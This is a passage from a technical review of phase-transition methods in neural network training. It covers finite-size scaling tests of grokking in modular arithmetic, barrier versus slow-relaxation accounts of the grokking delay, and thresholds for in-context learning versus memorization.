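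Two controls test the method. Without weight decay, the same curves cross at about s = 0, so an experimenter who tests only positive strengths sees no crossing and correctly finds no threshold. If the network instead starts from one millionth, the curves for t = 10 and t = 100 give a misleading crossing at 0.487, because the power law has not begun by then. An experimenter therefore needs to check that the decay follows a power law before trusting the crossing.

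The previous section's check, which starts one run above the long-run state and another below it, also bounds the threshold. These bounds do not depend on the power law, because neither run ever crosses the long-run strength. Suppose a feature counts as present when u exceeds 0.001. After a time of 100, the feature is present for s above 0.487 in networks that started at 1, and for s above 0.535 in networks that started at one millionth. After a time of 1,000, these two values are 0.5008 and 0.5036. The long-run threshold is 0.501, which lies between the two values at both times.

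In a large network, a run isn't guaranteed to stay on one side of its long-run state, but a gap between the two estimates that remains as training continues still suggests a first-order transition. Schülke reports a clear gap for magnets whose spins have five or seven possible values, both of which have weak first-order transitions. Runs of up to 6,000 updates were enough to show the gap with seven values, while the runs with five values, where the transition is weaker, lasted up to 40,000 updates.

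### Grokking in modular addition

*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the tests used for magnets to the standard grokking task, modular addition. A network receives two numbers and has to output the remainder when their sum is divided by a prime p. For p = 53, for example, 30 + 40 gives 17. The network trains on a fraction f of the p² possible pairs. The control parameter is f and the size variable is p.

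Bi and colleagues chose to vary p because increasing it enlarges the task without changing the network. Making the network wider or deeper would change the learning system. The network is a two-layer transformer with a width of 128, trained with a weight decay of 1.0. Because its width stays fixed, they expect that its capacity could become the bottleneck at much larger p.

The order parameter measures how concentrated the network's internal activity is on held-out pairs. This activity varies along 128 directions, and the order parameter is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the variance along the five strongest directions to the variance along the rest. It is 2.2 if the five strongest hold 90% of the variance and 4.6 if they hold 99%. When a network groks, a few regular patterns replace its diffuse activity, so the order parameter rises.

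The first sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and 10 training fractions from 0.15 to 0.80. The second covered 6 primes from 149 to 397 and 11 training fractions from 0.36 to 0.46. Both used 50 seeds for each combination of prime and fraction.

| Test | First sweep | Second sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing of the Binder curves | f = 0.390 | f = 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
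| AIC difference in favour of a growing peak | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest Binder value, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The curves steepened as p grew, and neither sweep showed a significant drift in the crossings. Bi and colleagues compared two formulas for the height of the susceptibility peak, a power of p and a curve that levels off. They used the AIC, a score for comparing fits, where a difference above 10 usually counts as strong evidence. Both formulas have two free parameters, so the difference in AIC depends only on their errors. Assuming one peak per prime, the squared error of the levelling curve was about 2.4 times that of the power law in the first sweep and about 16 times in the second.

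Subtraction and multiplication, tested only in the first sweep, gave crossings at 0.465 and 0.431 and smaller AIC differences of 9.2 and 8.7. Data collapse failed. Estimates of 1/ν ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which primes were included, and one version of the collapse fitted far better than the noise should allow, which suggests overfitting. Bi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this task behaves like a transition and that a smooth crossover describes it poorly, but they leave open whether the transition is continuous or first-order.

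### Size and training time vary together

All these runs had the same limit of 40,000 steps, with 512 examples per step. The following figures are calculated from these published settings and do not appear in the paper. A full run processes about 20.5 million examples. At a training fraction of 0.40, the training set has about 1,120 pairs for p = 53 and about 63,000 for p = 397. A full run therefore makes about 18,000 passes over the data for the smallest task and about 325 for the largest, a factor of 56. Each batch is also equal in size to 46% of the smallest training set but less than 1% of the largest, so the gradient noise probably differs too.

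Whether this distorts the result depends on how long grokking takes at each p. If it takes the same number of steps for every prime, all the runs are equally close to convergence and the objection doesn't apply. If a network has to see each pair a certain number of times, the runs with large primes are much further from convergence. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026), which also uses p as the size, fits the epoch of the transition with a decreasing power law in p. By that fit, larger primes need fewer passes through the data, but with a fixed number of steps the available passes fall as 1/p². The runs with larger primes get as close to convergence as the others only if the passes they need fall at least as fast.

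The stopping rule checks for convergence only in runs that grok. A run that groks continues for at least 5,000 more steps and stops early only once its order parameter is steady. A run that has not grokked ends at step 40,000. Its final value is an average over the last 1,000 steps, and a network on a long plateau looks steady over such a short window.

If runs with larger primes were further from convergence, they would need a larger training fraction to grok in time, so the measured boundary would rise with p. The boundary did rise, from 0.390 in the first sweep to 0.418 in the second, which used larger primes. But this is weak evidence of a convergence problem, because the rise is smaller than the spread of the crossings in the first sweep. That sweep had no training fractions between 0.35 and 0.40 or between 0.40 and 0.50.

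Longer runs would settle most of this. Repeating Bi and colleagues' second sweep with 400,000 and 4 million steps would show whether the crossing stays near 0.42, falls towards a positive limit or keeps falling. The boundary would probably be a result of limited training time, as it is in the two-weight network without weight decay, only if the crossing keeps falling.

Giving p = 397 as many passes as p = 53 would take about 2.2 million steps. In the first sweep, running all 50 seeds for one combination of prime and fraction took two to four hours on a data-centre GPU. Running them 56 times as long would take about five to nine days, and perhaps more for the largest prime. That is feasible for a few fractions near the crossing.

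Another check needs no new training. The experiments recorded the order parameter every 25 steps, so anyone with the training histories can repeat the analysis as if the runs had ended at step 10,000 or 20,000. If the crossing moves between those times and step 40,000, its location still depends on training time. The histories would also show what share of the runs at each prime reached the 40,000-step limit without grokking.

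### How much the other tests can bear

The location near 0.39 depends on which crossings are counted, because pairs of Binder curves crossed at more than one training fraction and Bi and colleagues kept only the group they considered dominant. A summary of the original sweep gives 0.411 for the same task. Multiple crossings are expected because this order parameter is nearly always positive. U is therefore close to 2/3 whenever the seeds agree, whether or not they have grokked, and dips where they disagree. Two curves whose dips differ in width and depth can cross on both sides of the dips. The location would be more convincing with a rule for choosing the side, fixed before looking at the data, and a wider range of fractions in the second sweep, which could not have found a crossing outside 0.36 to 0.46.

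The AIC comparison favours a power law for the peak, but it excludes only a peak that is already levelling off below p = 397 as a constant times 1 − e^(−bp). That curve can't grow faster than in proportion to p, so it can rise at most 2.7-fold between p = 149 and p = 397. If the true peak grew as p² for small primes and levelled off only when p was in the thousands, the power law would still fit this range much better than the curve, even though there was a crossover. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one simple alternative to the power law.

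Physicists usually calculate susceptibility by multiplying the variance of the order parameter by the size of the system, but Bi and colleagues multiply it by the number of seeds, which is always 50. Their peak therefore grows only if the variance between seeds grows. In the Ising magnet at its critical temperature, the corresponding variance shrinks slowly with size, but the susceptibility still grows because the variance is multiplied by the number of spins. The order parameter for grokking is a logarithm with no fixed upper limit, so its variance could grow simply because networks that grok reach higher values for larger primes.

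The negative Binder values at the two largest primes suggest a first-order transition, but the order parameter values for individual seeds formed one peak rather than two. A few seeds with unusually high values can make the Binder value, U, negative. For example, if 45 of 50 seeds have an order parameter of 1 and the other five have 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, U is −1.4. These high values could come from a first-order transition in which few seeds have crossed the barrier, or from slow learning in which few seeds have finished by step 40,000. Theories of grokking also disagree on which explanation is right. Starting some runs from networks that have already grokked would help distinguish the two, since a first-order transition should leave a gap between those runs and the others.

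These tests need to be checked on a learning problem where the transition point can be calculated independently. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) does this by varying the training step size, finding where the Binder curves for different matrix sizes cross, and comparing the crossing with a critical step size calculated from random-matrix theory.

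### Scaling the network or the data set

In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Ping Wang (2026) increased the size of the network instead of the task. The networks had from 81 to 2,001 parameters and learned XOR, a function of two binary inputs that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. During training, an algorithm let each unusually large gradient spill over to neighbouring weights on an artificial graph, which could make their gradients large too and so create an avalanche. The largest avalanche grew as N^D, where N is the number of parameters and D was about 0.90 before the networks learned the task and 1.20 afterwards. For random gradients, D stayed close to 1.

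This is finite-size scaling without a control parameter. D changes during training, so the result describes a training curve and cannot show whether a network's long-run state changes at some amount of data or regularization. XOR also has only four possible inputs, and the networks were trained and tested on all four, so Wang calls the event an abrupt learning transition rather than delayed generalization in the usual sense.

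The follow-up, *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026), does use modular addition with held-out examples. There D falls below 1 at grokking instead of rising above it, so the direction of the change depends on the task or the network. The crossing is evident only when the runs are aligned by the epoch at which each grokked, because networks of different sizes grok at very different times. The "ungrokked" comparison group includes every run that failed to generalize within the training budget, so some of those runs may just have been slow.

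Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, used the number of training examples as the system size. They trained networks to classify images of handwritten digits, using dropout, which switches off random neurons, during both training and testing. The control parameter was the test dropout rate. More training data reduced the loss at low test dropout rates and increased it at high ones. With a training dropout rate of 0.1, the loss curves for different amounts of data crossed at a test dropout rate of about 0.60.

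The raw curves clearly cross, but the data collapse is poor. A good collapse has a misfit of about 1, but Pan and colleagues got 26.6 with a training dropout of 0.1 and between 106 and 188 with training dropouts from 0.2 to 0.5. They attribute the larger misfits to the crossing moving towards a test dropout of 1, which leaves little data beyond the crossing.

They favour a type of transition in which the critical region shrinks only with the logarithm of the size. An ordinary power law fits equally well, with an average misfit of 123 over the five dropout rates, compared with 124 for the logarithmic form. The two are hard to distinguish because the sizes range only from 10,000 to 60,000 examples. At a training dropout of 0.1, the critical region narrows by about a fifth over that range in both fits. Telling them apart would require a much wider range of sizes.

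Pan and colleagues stopped each run when the validation loss had not improved for 20 epochs, and they interpret the results as the limit of infinite training time. In one of their phases, at training dropout rates above about 0.7, the network "cannot learn" and more data makes no difference. The stopping rule would also end the run of a network that stays on a plateau for more than 20 epochs before it starts to learn, and the study would place that network in the same phase.

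## Grokking: phase transition, trapped state or slow relaxation

For most of a grokking run, the network looks as if it has memorized its examples and stopped learning. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the effect in *Grokking*, where they trained small transformers to fill in tables of mathematical operations. One table gives x divided by y modulo 97 for every pair of numbers. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, trains on half of the entries and has to predict the rest.

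In their best-known run, training accuracy was close to 100% before step 1,000. Test accuracy hardly moved until step 100,000 and came close to 100% only near step 1,000,000. They limited most of their other experiments to 100,000 steps, and with that limit this network would have counted as a failure.

Networks take longer to generalize when they train on less data. On another task, combining permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues measured the median time for test accuracy to reach 99%. When the training set held 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened this time by 40% to 50%. At that rate, training ten times longer would lower the apparent threshold by about six percentage points. Such exponential growth would keep the learning time finite for any amount of data, so it implies no limiting threshold.

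In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) argue that the time to generalize becomes infinite at a critical amount of data, and derive this amount for a simplified network that adds two numbers from 0 to 9. The network gives each number an adjustable vector and adds the two vectors, and a decoder turns the sum into the answer. Suppose the training set contains 2 + 5 and 3 + 4. Both answers are 7, so if the decoder gives different outputs for different vectors, the vectors for 2 and 5 must have the same sum as those for 3 and 4. Enough equations like this force the ten vectors onto an evenly spaced line, and the network can then add pairs it has never seen.

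Ignoring order, there are 55 pairs, and a training set with about 22 of them (40%) is usually enough to determine the line. With fewer pairs, other arrangements usually fit the examples equally well, and more training can't distinguish the line from them. Above the threshold, learning takes roughly 1/(ηk) steps, where η is the learning rate and k is the curvature of a simplified loss along its slowest direction. With η = 0.001, this is 10,000 steps for k = 0.1 and 100,000 for k = 0.01. The average k falls as the training set shrinks, so the theory predicts slower learning near 40%. Trained networks did slow down there, but their learning times matched the theory only qualitatively.

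### When a run counts as a failure

For the simplified network, researchers can tell whether it will never generalize by checking whether the training set determines the line. For transformers, they have to choose a cutoff in training steps. Liu and colleagues place a network in the "memorization" phase if its training accuracy passes 90% within 100,000 steps and its test accuracy does not. This definition puts the division network that generalized near step 1,000,000 in the memorization phase. The boundary between grokking and memorization in their phase diagrams is therefore an apparent threshold that depends on the 100,000-step budget.

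Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, tried to set the cutoff from data. They trained networks with settings known to produce grokking and fitted the generalization time to a formula in the training fraction r. For modular addition, with r in percent, it is

t(r) = 1.09 × 10¹⁵ · r^(−7.73) + 1,443.

The fitted time is about 5,600 steps at 30% of the data, 18,500 at 25% and 97,000 at 20%. When they tried other settings, they stopped any run that had not generalized by 1,000 steps after the fitted time.

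The rule makes the budget depend on the amount of data, which is better than using a single cutoff for every run. But a margin of 1,000 steps is only about 1% of the fitted time at 20% of the data. The rule also applies times from one set of hyperparameters to others that may simply be slower. Notsawo and colleagues acknowledge that a run stopped this way might have grokked later, and that their formula breaks down as r approaches zero. The formula is finite for every positive r, so it cannot identify a data threshold.

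In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, Opus and Lu (2026) trained 16 networks on addition modulo 113 at each of three training fractions, for at most 40,000 epochs. None grokked at 25%, 11 grokked at 30% and all 16 grokked at 40%. Every successful run at 30% ended after epoch 31,000, close to the limit, so the apparent threshold near 30% may depend on the cutoff.

The average run lasted about 11,500 epochs at 40% and 37,000 at 30%, counting unfinished runs as 40,000. If the time kept growing at the same rate, a typical run at 25% would need at least 66,000 epochs. Slow convergence would therefore be enough to explain the 16 failures at 25%, although they don't rule out a true threshold. The comparison is rough because the random splits also differed between training fractions.

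### A first-order transition in the long-run state

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) calculates what a network looks like at equilibrium, not how it changes over time. The training adds random noise to every step and continues until the distribution of the weights stops changing. The control parameters are the noise, the number of examples and the network's width. They enter the calculation through one combination, in which doubling the number of examples has the same effect as halving the variance of the noise.

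In Rubin and colleagues' first model, the correct output depends on one hidden direction in the input, through a large linear part and a smaller cubic part. The order parameter is the overlap between a single neuron's weights and the hidden direction. Below the transition, every neuron's overlap fluctuates around zero. At the transition, new and equally probable states appear with overlaps near +1 and −1. Some neurons specialize by moving into these states, while the rest stay near zero. Rubin and colleagues compare the specialized neurons to droplets forming in a vapour. With more data or less noise, all the neurons eventually specialize.

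So the overlap of an individual neuron jumps, but the output of the whole network changes continuously as more neurons switch. In a second model, which learns modular addition, the two kinds of neuron coexist for noise variances from about 0.227 down to 0.175, and the network's error falls by about 30% over this range.

Rubin and colleagues tested the first model by training ensembles of 200 networks at several sizes. The change near a noise variance of 0.18 became sharper as they scaled up the width, input dimension and data together, and the distribution of overlaps approached the theoretical one. This is good evidence for a transition in the long-run state of that model.

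The theory is much weaker evidence about the delay in grokking. To make the calculation possible, it replaces the training examples with an average over all inputs, which removes the difference between training and test error. The modular-addition model likewise trains on every pair, so it has no held-out pairs to generalize to. The paper reports a gap between training and test performance in separate experiments with finite data, but the theory includes neither memorization nor a waiting time.

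### Escape from a metastable state

A first-order transition can cause a long delay if the network starts in the wrong valley. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner) creates this situation deliberately. A three-layer linear network with 170 weights has to learn two features of strengths 0.9 and 0.8. As the weight decay rises, the solution containing the weaker feature disappears at about 0.36, and the one containing the stronger feature at about 0.42.

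Ersoy and Wiesner trained networks with weight decay just above one of these values, so that the networks lost a feature, then lowered the weight decay to 0.32 and continued training. At 0.32, a network with random starting weights learned both features in about 10 epochs. A network that had lost the weaker feature recovered it abruptly after about 5,500 epochs. A network that had lost both features took more than 10,000 epochs to recover them, one at a time.

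With the same final settings, the delay was 10 or 5,500 epochs depending on the starting weights, which is an example of hysteresis. But the result is also a problem for the theory, because ordinary grokking begins from random weights and the randomly initialized network didn't get trapped. To explain ordinary grokking this way, researchers would have to show that memorization itself leads a network into a metastable state.

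The chosen weight decay also complicates the interpretation. By the paper's formulas, the states with and without the weaker feature have equal loss at a weight decay of about 0.3. At 0.32, the state without the feature is slightly better, with a loss of 0.320 against 0.340, so the network seems to have escaped towards a higher loss. This can happen because batch noise tends to be stronger where the errors are larger and may push a network out of the state with lower loss. But the paper describes the event as an escape from a metastable state to the best one, which is inconsistent with these losses. Repeating the experiment at a weight decay of 0.25 would avoid the problem.

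In another experiment, Ersoy and Wiesner reproduced the usual grokking curve with only 25 training examples and a weight decay of 0.0025. The test error stayed high for about 1,500 epochs and then fell close to the training error. A barrier is unlikely to have caused this delay, since the formulas give a barrier height of about 10⁻⁸ for a feature of strength 0.8. The stated batch size of 64 exceeded the number of examples, so there may have been no batch noise. The network started with the weaker feature almost absent, and three-layer linear networks stay on very long plateaus from such a start even without a barrier.

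### Relaxation without a barrier

A third account compares grokking to the slow relaxation of a glass. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) treats the training loss as an energy. Memorization corresponds to rapid cooling, which leaves the network far from equilibrium, and generalization is the slow approach to equilibrium that follows. Zhang, Shang and colleagues looked for a barrier between the memorizing and generalizing states by measuring the volume of weight space that produces each combination of training loss and test accuracy. The logarithm of this volume is the entropy, and a barrier would appear as a region of low entropy between the two states.

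Ordinary training can't provide this measurement because it follows only a narrow path through parameter space, so Zhang and colleagues used Wang–Landau sampling.

1. Divide the possible values of training loss and test accuracy into a grid, and start with an entropy estimate of zero in every cell.
2. Move the weights like particles with friction and random kicks, and raise the estimate for each cell the network visits.
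3. Push the network towards cells where the current estimate is low, so that it leaves regions it has already explored.
4. Make the additions smaller over time. When the network visits all cells about equally often, the accumulated estimates give the differences in entropy.

They applied this to one-layer transformers learning arithmetic modulo 67 from half of all pairs. For x + y and x² + y, which both produced grokking, the entropy map showed that at low training loss, no barrier separated memorizing states from generalizing ones. Most of the volume at low loss belonged to networks that generalized. Ordinary training followed an L-shaped path, reaching low loss first and high test accuracy later.

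Power and colleagues' networks never generalized on a third operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of the table. Zhang and colleagues studied the same operation modulo 67 and found that the highest-entropy states at low loss did not generalize either. This suggests that longer training would be unlikely to help, even if the network reached equilibrium. However, sampling could miss a generalizing solution that occupies a very small volume.

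The map's main limitation is that it has only two coordinates. Two groups of networks can have the same loss and accuracy but lie far apart in weight space, separated by a barrier that the map doesn't show. It is also hard to know when to stop sampling. Zhang and colleagues stopped when the map no longer changed substantially, after 20 to 80 million updates. For x + y alone, this took roughly 6,000 GPU-hours.

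Zhang and colleagues also argue against a first-order transition because the test accuracy of the highest-entropy state changes continuously with training loss. This argument is weaker, because the average properties of a mixture of two phases also change continuously. When water boils at constant pressure, the average density of the water and steam falls smoothly as heat enters, although each molecule is in one phase or the other. Rubin and colleagues predict a similar mixture of neurons and a continuous change in the network's output.

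The map shows that a barrier isn't needed to explain the delay in these transformers, but it doesn't establish that they are glasses. Zhang and colleagues leave a quantitative comparison with structural glasses to future work, which could use the aging test from the earlier section on glasses.

Opus and Lu tried a different test, borrowed from the theory of disordered magnets. They compared the weights of independently trained networks to see whether the distribution of their similarities changed at grokking. They first had to match up the neurons, because two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order. Their code rearranged the weights but not the biases, so it changed what the networks computed. They reported the preregistered outcome as "undetermined". The spread of the similarities grew by a factor of 5.6 in the one group they could analyze, but the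 faulty matching may have affected this number too.

### Telling a barrier from a slope

A network waiting behind a barrier and a network moving slowly downhill can have the same test curve. They respond differently to noise. In the usual theory of escape over a barrier of height E, the average waiting time is

τ = τ₀·e^(E/T),

where T is the strength of the noise. For SGD, T is roughly proportional to η/B, with η the learning rate and B the batch size, so the waiting time grows as e^(cB/η) for some constant c. If cB/η is 8, halving the batch size makes the escape about 55 times faster.

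| Experiment | If there is a barrier | If there is only a slope |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the batch size at a fixed learning rate | The wait becomes exponentially shorter | The number of steps changes little |
| Halve the learning rate at a fixed batch size | The wait grows exponentially | The wait roughly doubles |
| Continue copies of one network from the plateau with different batch orders | The copies generalize at widely different times | The copies generalize at similar times |
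| Use the whole training set at every step | The network stays trapped unless it gets noise from another source | The network still generalizes |

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* varied the learning rate η over a factor of ten and kept the batch size B at 64. The logarithm of the escape time was nearly linear in B/η, with an R² (the share of the variation that the fit accounts for) of 0.991. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because times that simply doubled whenever the learning rate halved would give an R² of about 0.91 at the same five learning rates. Changing the batch size would separate the two explanations much better.

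*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested a related law on 500 small networks learning addition modulo 53. The law relates the time between memorization and generalization to the change in free energy, a score that combines a network's loss with its complexity. The analysis included only the 168 networks that grokked. Lakkapragada judged their trend consistent with the law, but the fit had a low R². A second test used 60 models of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. It was inconclusive because the direction of the trend depended on the method used to detect transitions.

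Even a good fit would not have shown that a barrier exists. The escape time depends on the height of the barrier above the starting state, but Lakkapragada measured the difference between the starting and final states. Two valleys can differ greatly in depth and have a low pass between them. Leaving out the 332 networks that didn't grok also biases the result if some of them were merely slow.

Several results on modular arithmetic favour slow relaxation down a slope over escape from a trapped state. Notsawo and colleagues used the whole training set at each step by default, and so did Zhang and colleagues in their ordinary training runs. Both groups saw grokking without batch noise to carry a network over a barrier. However, the optimizer can disturb the weights even without random batches. Notsawo and colleagues found oscillations in the loss of networks that grok, and sudden changes in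 curvature during training. These disturbances might act like noise, but the formula with η/B does not describe them.

The length of the delay also fits a slope reasonably well. *Omnigrok* (2022) proposes that a network memorizes with large weights and generalizes only after the weights have slowly shrunk. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turn this idea into a formula. Let V be the sum of the squared weights. Up to a constant factor,

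delay ≈ (1/ηλ)·ln(V at memorization / V after grokking),

where λ is the weight decay. In their experiments the ratio of the two values of V ranged from 7.5 to 28.5, which gives a delay of about 2,000 to 3,300 steps when ηλ is 0.001. Doubling the weight decay should halve the delay.

Across 293 runs, including modular addition and multiplication, Truong and colleagues found that the grokking delay was inversely proportional to the weight decay (R² = 0.97) and to the learning rate (R² = 0.92). A version of the law, applied at the moment of memorization, predicted the delay with an average error of about 35%. The formula has no term for a barrier or for the batch size. In another fit, which Opus and Lu attribute to Kataria (2026), the time to grok was a power of the learning rate, with an exponent of −0.5. As the learning rate falls, this time grows more slowly than the inverse proportionality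 expected on a simple slope, and the growth is far from exponential.

Shrinking weights cannot explain every case. The formula gives an infinite delay without weight decay, but the division network of Power and colleagues had no weight decay and still generalized near step 1,000,000. Zhang and colleagues also built an optimizer from their sampling method that generalized while the size of the weights kept growing. Both this optimizer and AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay) took about 2,000 steps to generalize. The new optimizer mostly removed the delay after memorization, so it must have fit the training examples later than AdamW did.

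The earlier check, starting a run from a network that already generalizes, shows whether the general solution is stable under conditions in which new networks fail to generalize. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma et al., 2023) continued training grokked networks on smaller data sets and found that their test accuracy could fall back to a low level, which it calls "ungrokking". This suggests that the long-run state changes when there is too little data, so not every failure to grok comes from stopping training too early.

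### Progress before test accuracy rises

If a network is moving down a slope, some measurement should change steadily while test accuracy is flat. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Lieberum reverse-engineered a small transformer trained on modular addition. The network represents numbers as waves of a few frequencies and combines them with trigonometric identities. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues used this to separate the general solution from the memorized one.

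They define two progress measures. For the restricted loss, they keep only the few important frequencies in the network's output, which shows how well the general solution would do without interference from memorization. For the excluded loss, they remove those frequencies and measure the loss on the training examples, which shows how much the network still relies on memorization. Both measures change gradually during the plateau, before test accuracy jumps.

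A simple calculation shows how gradual growth can look abrupt. Suppose a network chooses among 113 answers. The general solution adds g to the score of the correct one, and memorization adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score. Let g start at 0.001 and double every 500 steps. Accuracy is only about 2% at step 4,000 and 8% at step 5,000, but it reaches about 99% by step 6,150. The growth rate of g never changes, and g has already increased a thousandfold by step 5,000.

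Google PAIR describes a simpler example, in which a network has to ignore distracting digits in its input. Most of the weights move smoothly from the memorizing solution to the general one. The test loss drops sharply when weight decay removes the last weights connected to the distracting digits.

Smooth progress is evidence against a network simply waiting behind a barrier, because the measure for a waiting network would fluctuate around a constant value until the network escaped. It doesn't rule out a barrier at another stage, such as before the general solution starts to form. Researchers need to know the general solution before they can define such measures, and Nanda and colleagues worked it out from a network that had already grokked.

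### Which accounts are compatible

Progress within a run can be smooth even if there is a phase transition in a control parameter. Liu and colleagues, and Bi and colleagues in their scaling test, make claims about the amount of data as a control parameter, while Rubin and colleagues consider noise, data and width. The delay law, the glass account and the progress measures describe how single runs develop over time at fixed settings. The metastable account makes both kinds of claim, since it needs a transition in the weight decay to create the trap and noise for the run to escape it.

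The missing barrier may therefore seem to conflict with a first-order transition only because researchers looked too far from the transition. In the first-order landscape from the first section, a system can be trapped at zero only near the transition. Zhang and colleagues sampled networks trained on half of all pairs, whereas Bi and colleagues placed the boundary for modular addition near 40%, though with a different transformer and a limit of 40,000 steps. A barrier could exist close to the boundary and be absent at 50%.

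Entropy maps at training fractions of 35%, 40% and 45% would test this directly. Varying the batch size at each fraction, with the learning rate fixed, would take less compute. If the delay becomes exponentially sensitive to batch size only near the boundary, the barrier and slope accounts each describe part of the range. If the delay stays insensitive to batch size everywhere, the long delays near the boundary probably come from a flattening slope, as in the simplified network of Liu and colleagues.

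## In-context learning: which thresholds move with longer training

Transformers that learn tasks from examples in their input often find the general solution first and may later replace it with a memorized one. This is the reverse of grokking, in which networks memorize first and generalize later. An experiment that stops early can therefore show generalization that would not have lasted.

In-context learning means working out a task from examples in the input, without changing the weights. Suppose each input is a series of number pairs in which the second number is a fixed multiple of the first, and the network has to complete the last pair. If the only multiples in training are 3 and 7, the network can memorize these two tasks and use the examples only to tell which one applies. Or it can learn the general rule of estimating the multiple from the examples. On a new task with the pair (2,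 10.2), the general rule gives a multiple of about 5, whereas the memorizing network picks 7, the closer of its two memorized multiples.

Memorization has a lower loss on the training tasks than the general rule does. A network that has memorized 3 and 7 as the only possible multiples can identify the right one from one noisy example, while a network that uses the general rule needs several examples to average out the noise. This advantage shrinks with more training tasks but doesn't vanish for any finite number. A network with enough capacity and training time should therefore end up memorizing, but in experiments, networks generalize when they train on enough tasks.

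### A threshold in the number of training tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied in-context learning with linear regression. Each task is a list of eight hidden weights, and the correct output is the weighted sum of eight input numbers plus some noise. Before training, they drew K tasks at random. Every training sequence used one of these tasks with up to 16 new examples, so a limited number of tasks could produce an unlimited number of sequences.

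The best predictor for the training tasks averages the K lists of weights, giving each a share proportional to e^(−E/2σ²), where E is the list's total squared error on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. The best predictor for new tasks is ridge regression, a version of least squares that pulls its estimates slightly towards zero. With σ² = 0.25 and the pair (2, 10.2), the first predictor gives 7 about 600 times the share of 3, while ridge regression estimates 4.8.

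With up to about 64 tasks, an eight-layer transformer behaved like the memorizing predictor. With 32,768 tasks, it matched ridge regression, even on new tasks. To locate the threshold, Raventós and colleagues gave the network more sequences per task. This moved its predictions away from ridge regression when there were 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, and closer to it when there were 32,768. The method resembles the crossing test for magnets, with the amount of data per task in place of the system size.

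When Raventós and colleagues doubled training from 500,000 steps to a million, the threshold stayed between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, which did not change when they extended training from 500,000 steps to two million. They recorded when each small network came closest to ridge regression before turning towards memorization. For up to 1,024 tasks, this time grew as K^0.47, where K is the number of tasks. With more tasks, the network kept approaching ridge regression for the whole run. They conclude that the threshold reflects a real change in how the networks learn, not just a lack of training.

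If the K^0.47 law had continued, training four times as long would have raised the threshold by a factor of 4^(1/0.47), or about 19. The experiment rules this out, but not a steeper law. If the turning time grew as K³ near the threshold, four times as much training would raise the threshold by a factor of only 1.6, which is hard to see when each number of tasks tested is double the last. The learning rate also fell towards zero during each run, which makes any network stop changing. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge both this and the finite length of their runs.

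### Limited capacity or a race

Such a threshold has two main explanations. It may be a capacity threshold, where the network can store only so many tasks and the general rule is the best it can do beyond that number. Or it may be a kinetic threshold, where the network could store all the tasks but learns the general rule before it finishes memorizing them. Memorizing more tasks takes longer, while learning the general rule takes about the same time, so the network learns the general rule first when there are enough tasks.

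Changing the size of the network doesn't clearly show which explanation is right. Raventós and colleagues raised the threshold of their smaller transformer by making it wider or deeper, as the capacity explanation predicts, but the threshold could also have risen because a larger network memorizes faster. Widening their larger transformer didn't change its threshold.

Networks that learn the general rule and then lose it provide better evidence. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on data they could predict either by using examples in the input or by memorizing the answers. In-context learning often appeared and then faded while the training loss kept falling. A network that eventually memorizes its training set evidently has enough capacity to do so, which means limited capacity can't explain why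 it generalized first.

### How memorization slows the general circuit

*Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) analyzes the race between memorizing labels and learning to copy them from the input, using a small transformer with one attention layer. The training set has K items, each a random vector with a label of +1 or −1. Each input contains 100 labelled items, then repeats one of them without its label, which the network has to predict. The network can copy the label from the input or recall it from its weights. New items test copying, and training items that don't appear among the labelled examples test recall.

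The network memorized and never learned to copy with far fewer than 10,000 items, but learned to copy without memorizing when there were far more. Close to this threshold, in about 250 runs with 9,666 items that differed only in their seeds, some networks learned to copy fairly early and the others did not learn within about 450,000 steps, with few in between.

To explain this, Nguyen and Reddy reduced the attention layer to two numbers. One, β, measures how selectively it picks out the matching item, and the other, w, measures how strongly the copied label affects the answer. Early in training they follow

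dw/dt = (c/N)·(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c/N)·w·e^β

where N is the number of labelled items in the input and c₂ lies between 0 and 1. The factor c is the average probability that the memorizing part of the network gives to the wrong label. It starts at about one half and falls as that part learns. Once the memorizing part gives the right label a probability of 99%, c is 0.01 and both rates have fallen about fiftyfold. The examples that would have taught the network to copy now produce almost no error, so they produce almost no gradient.

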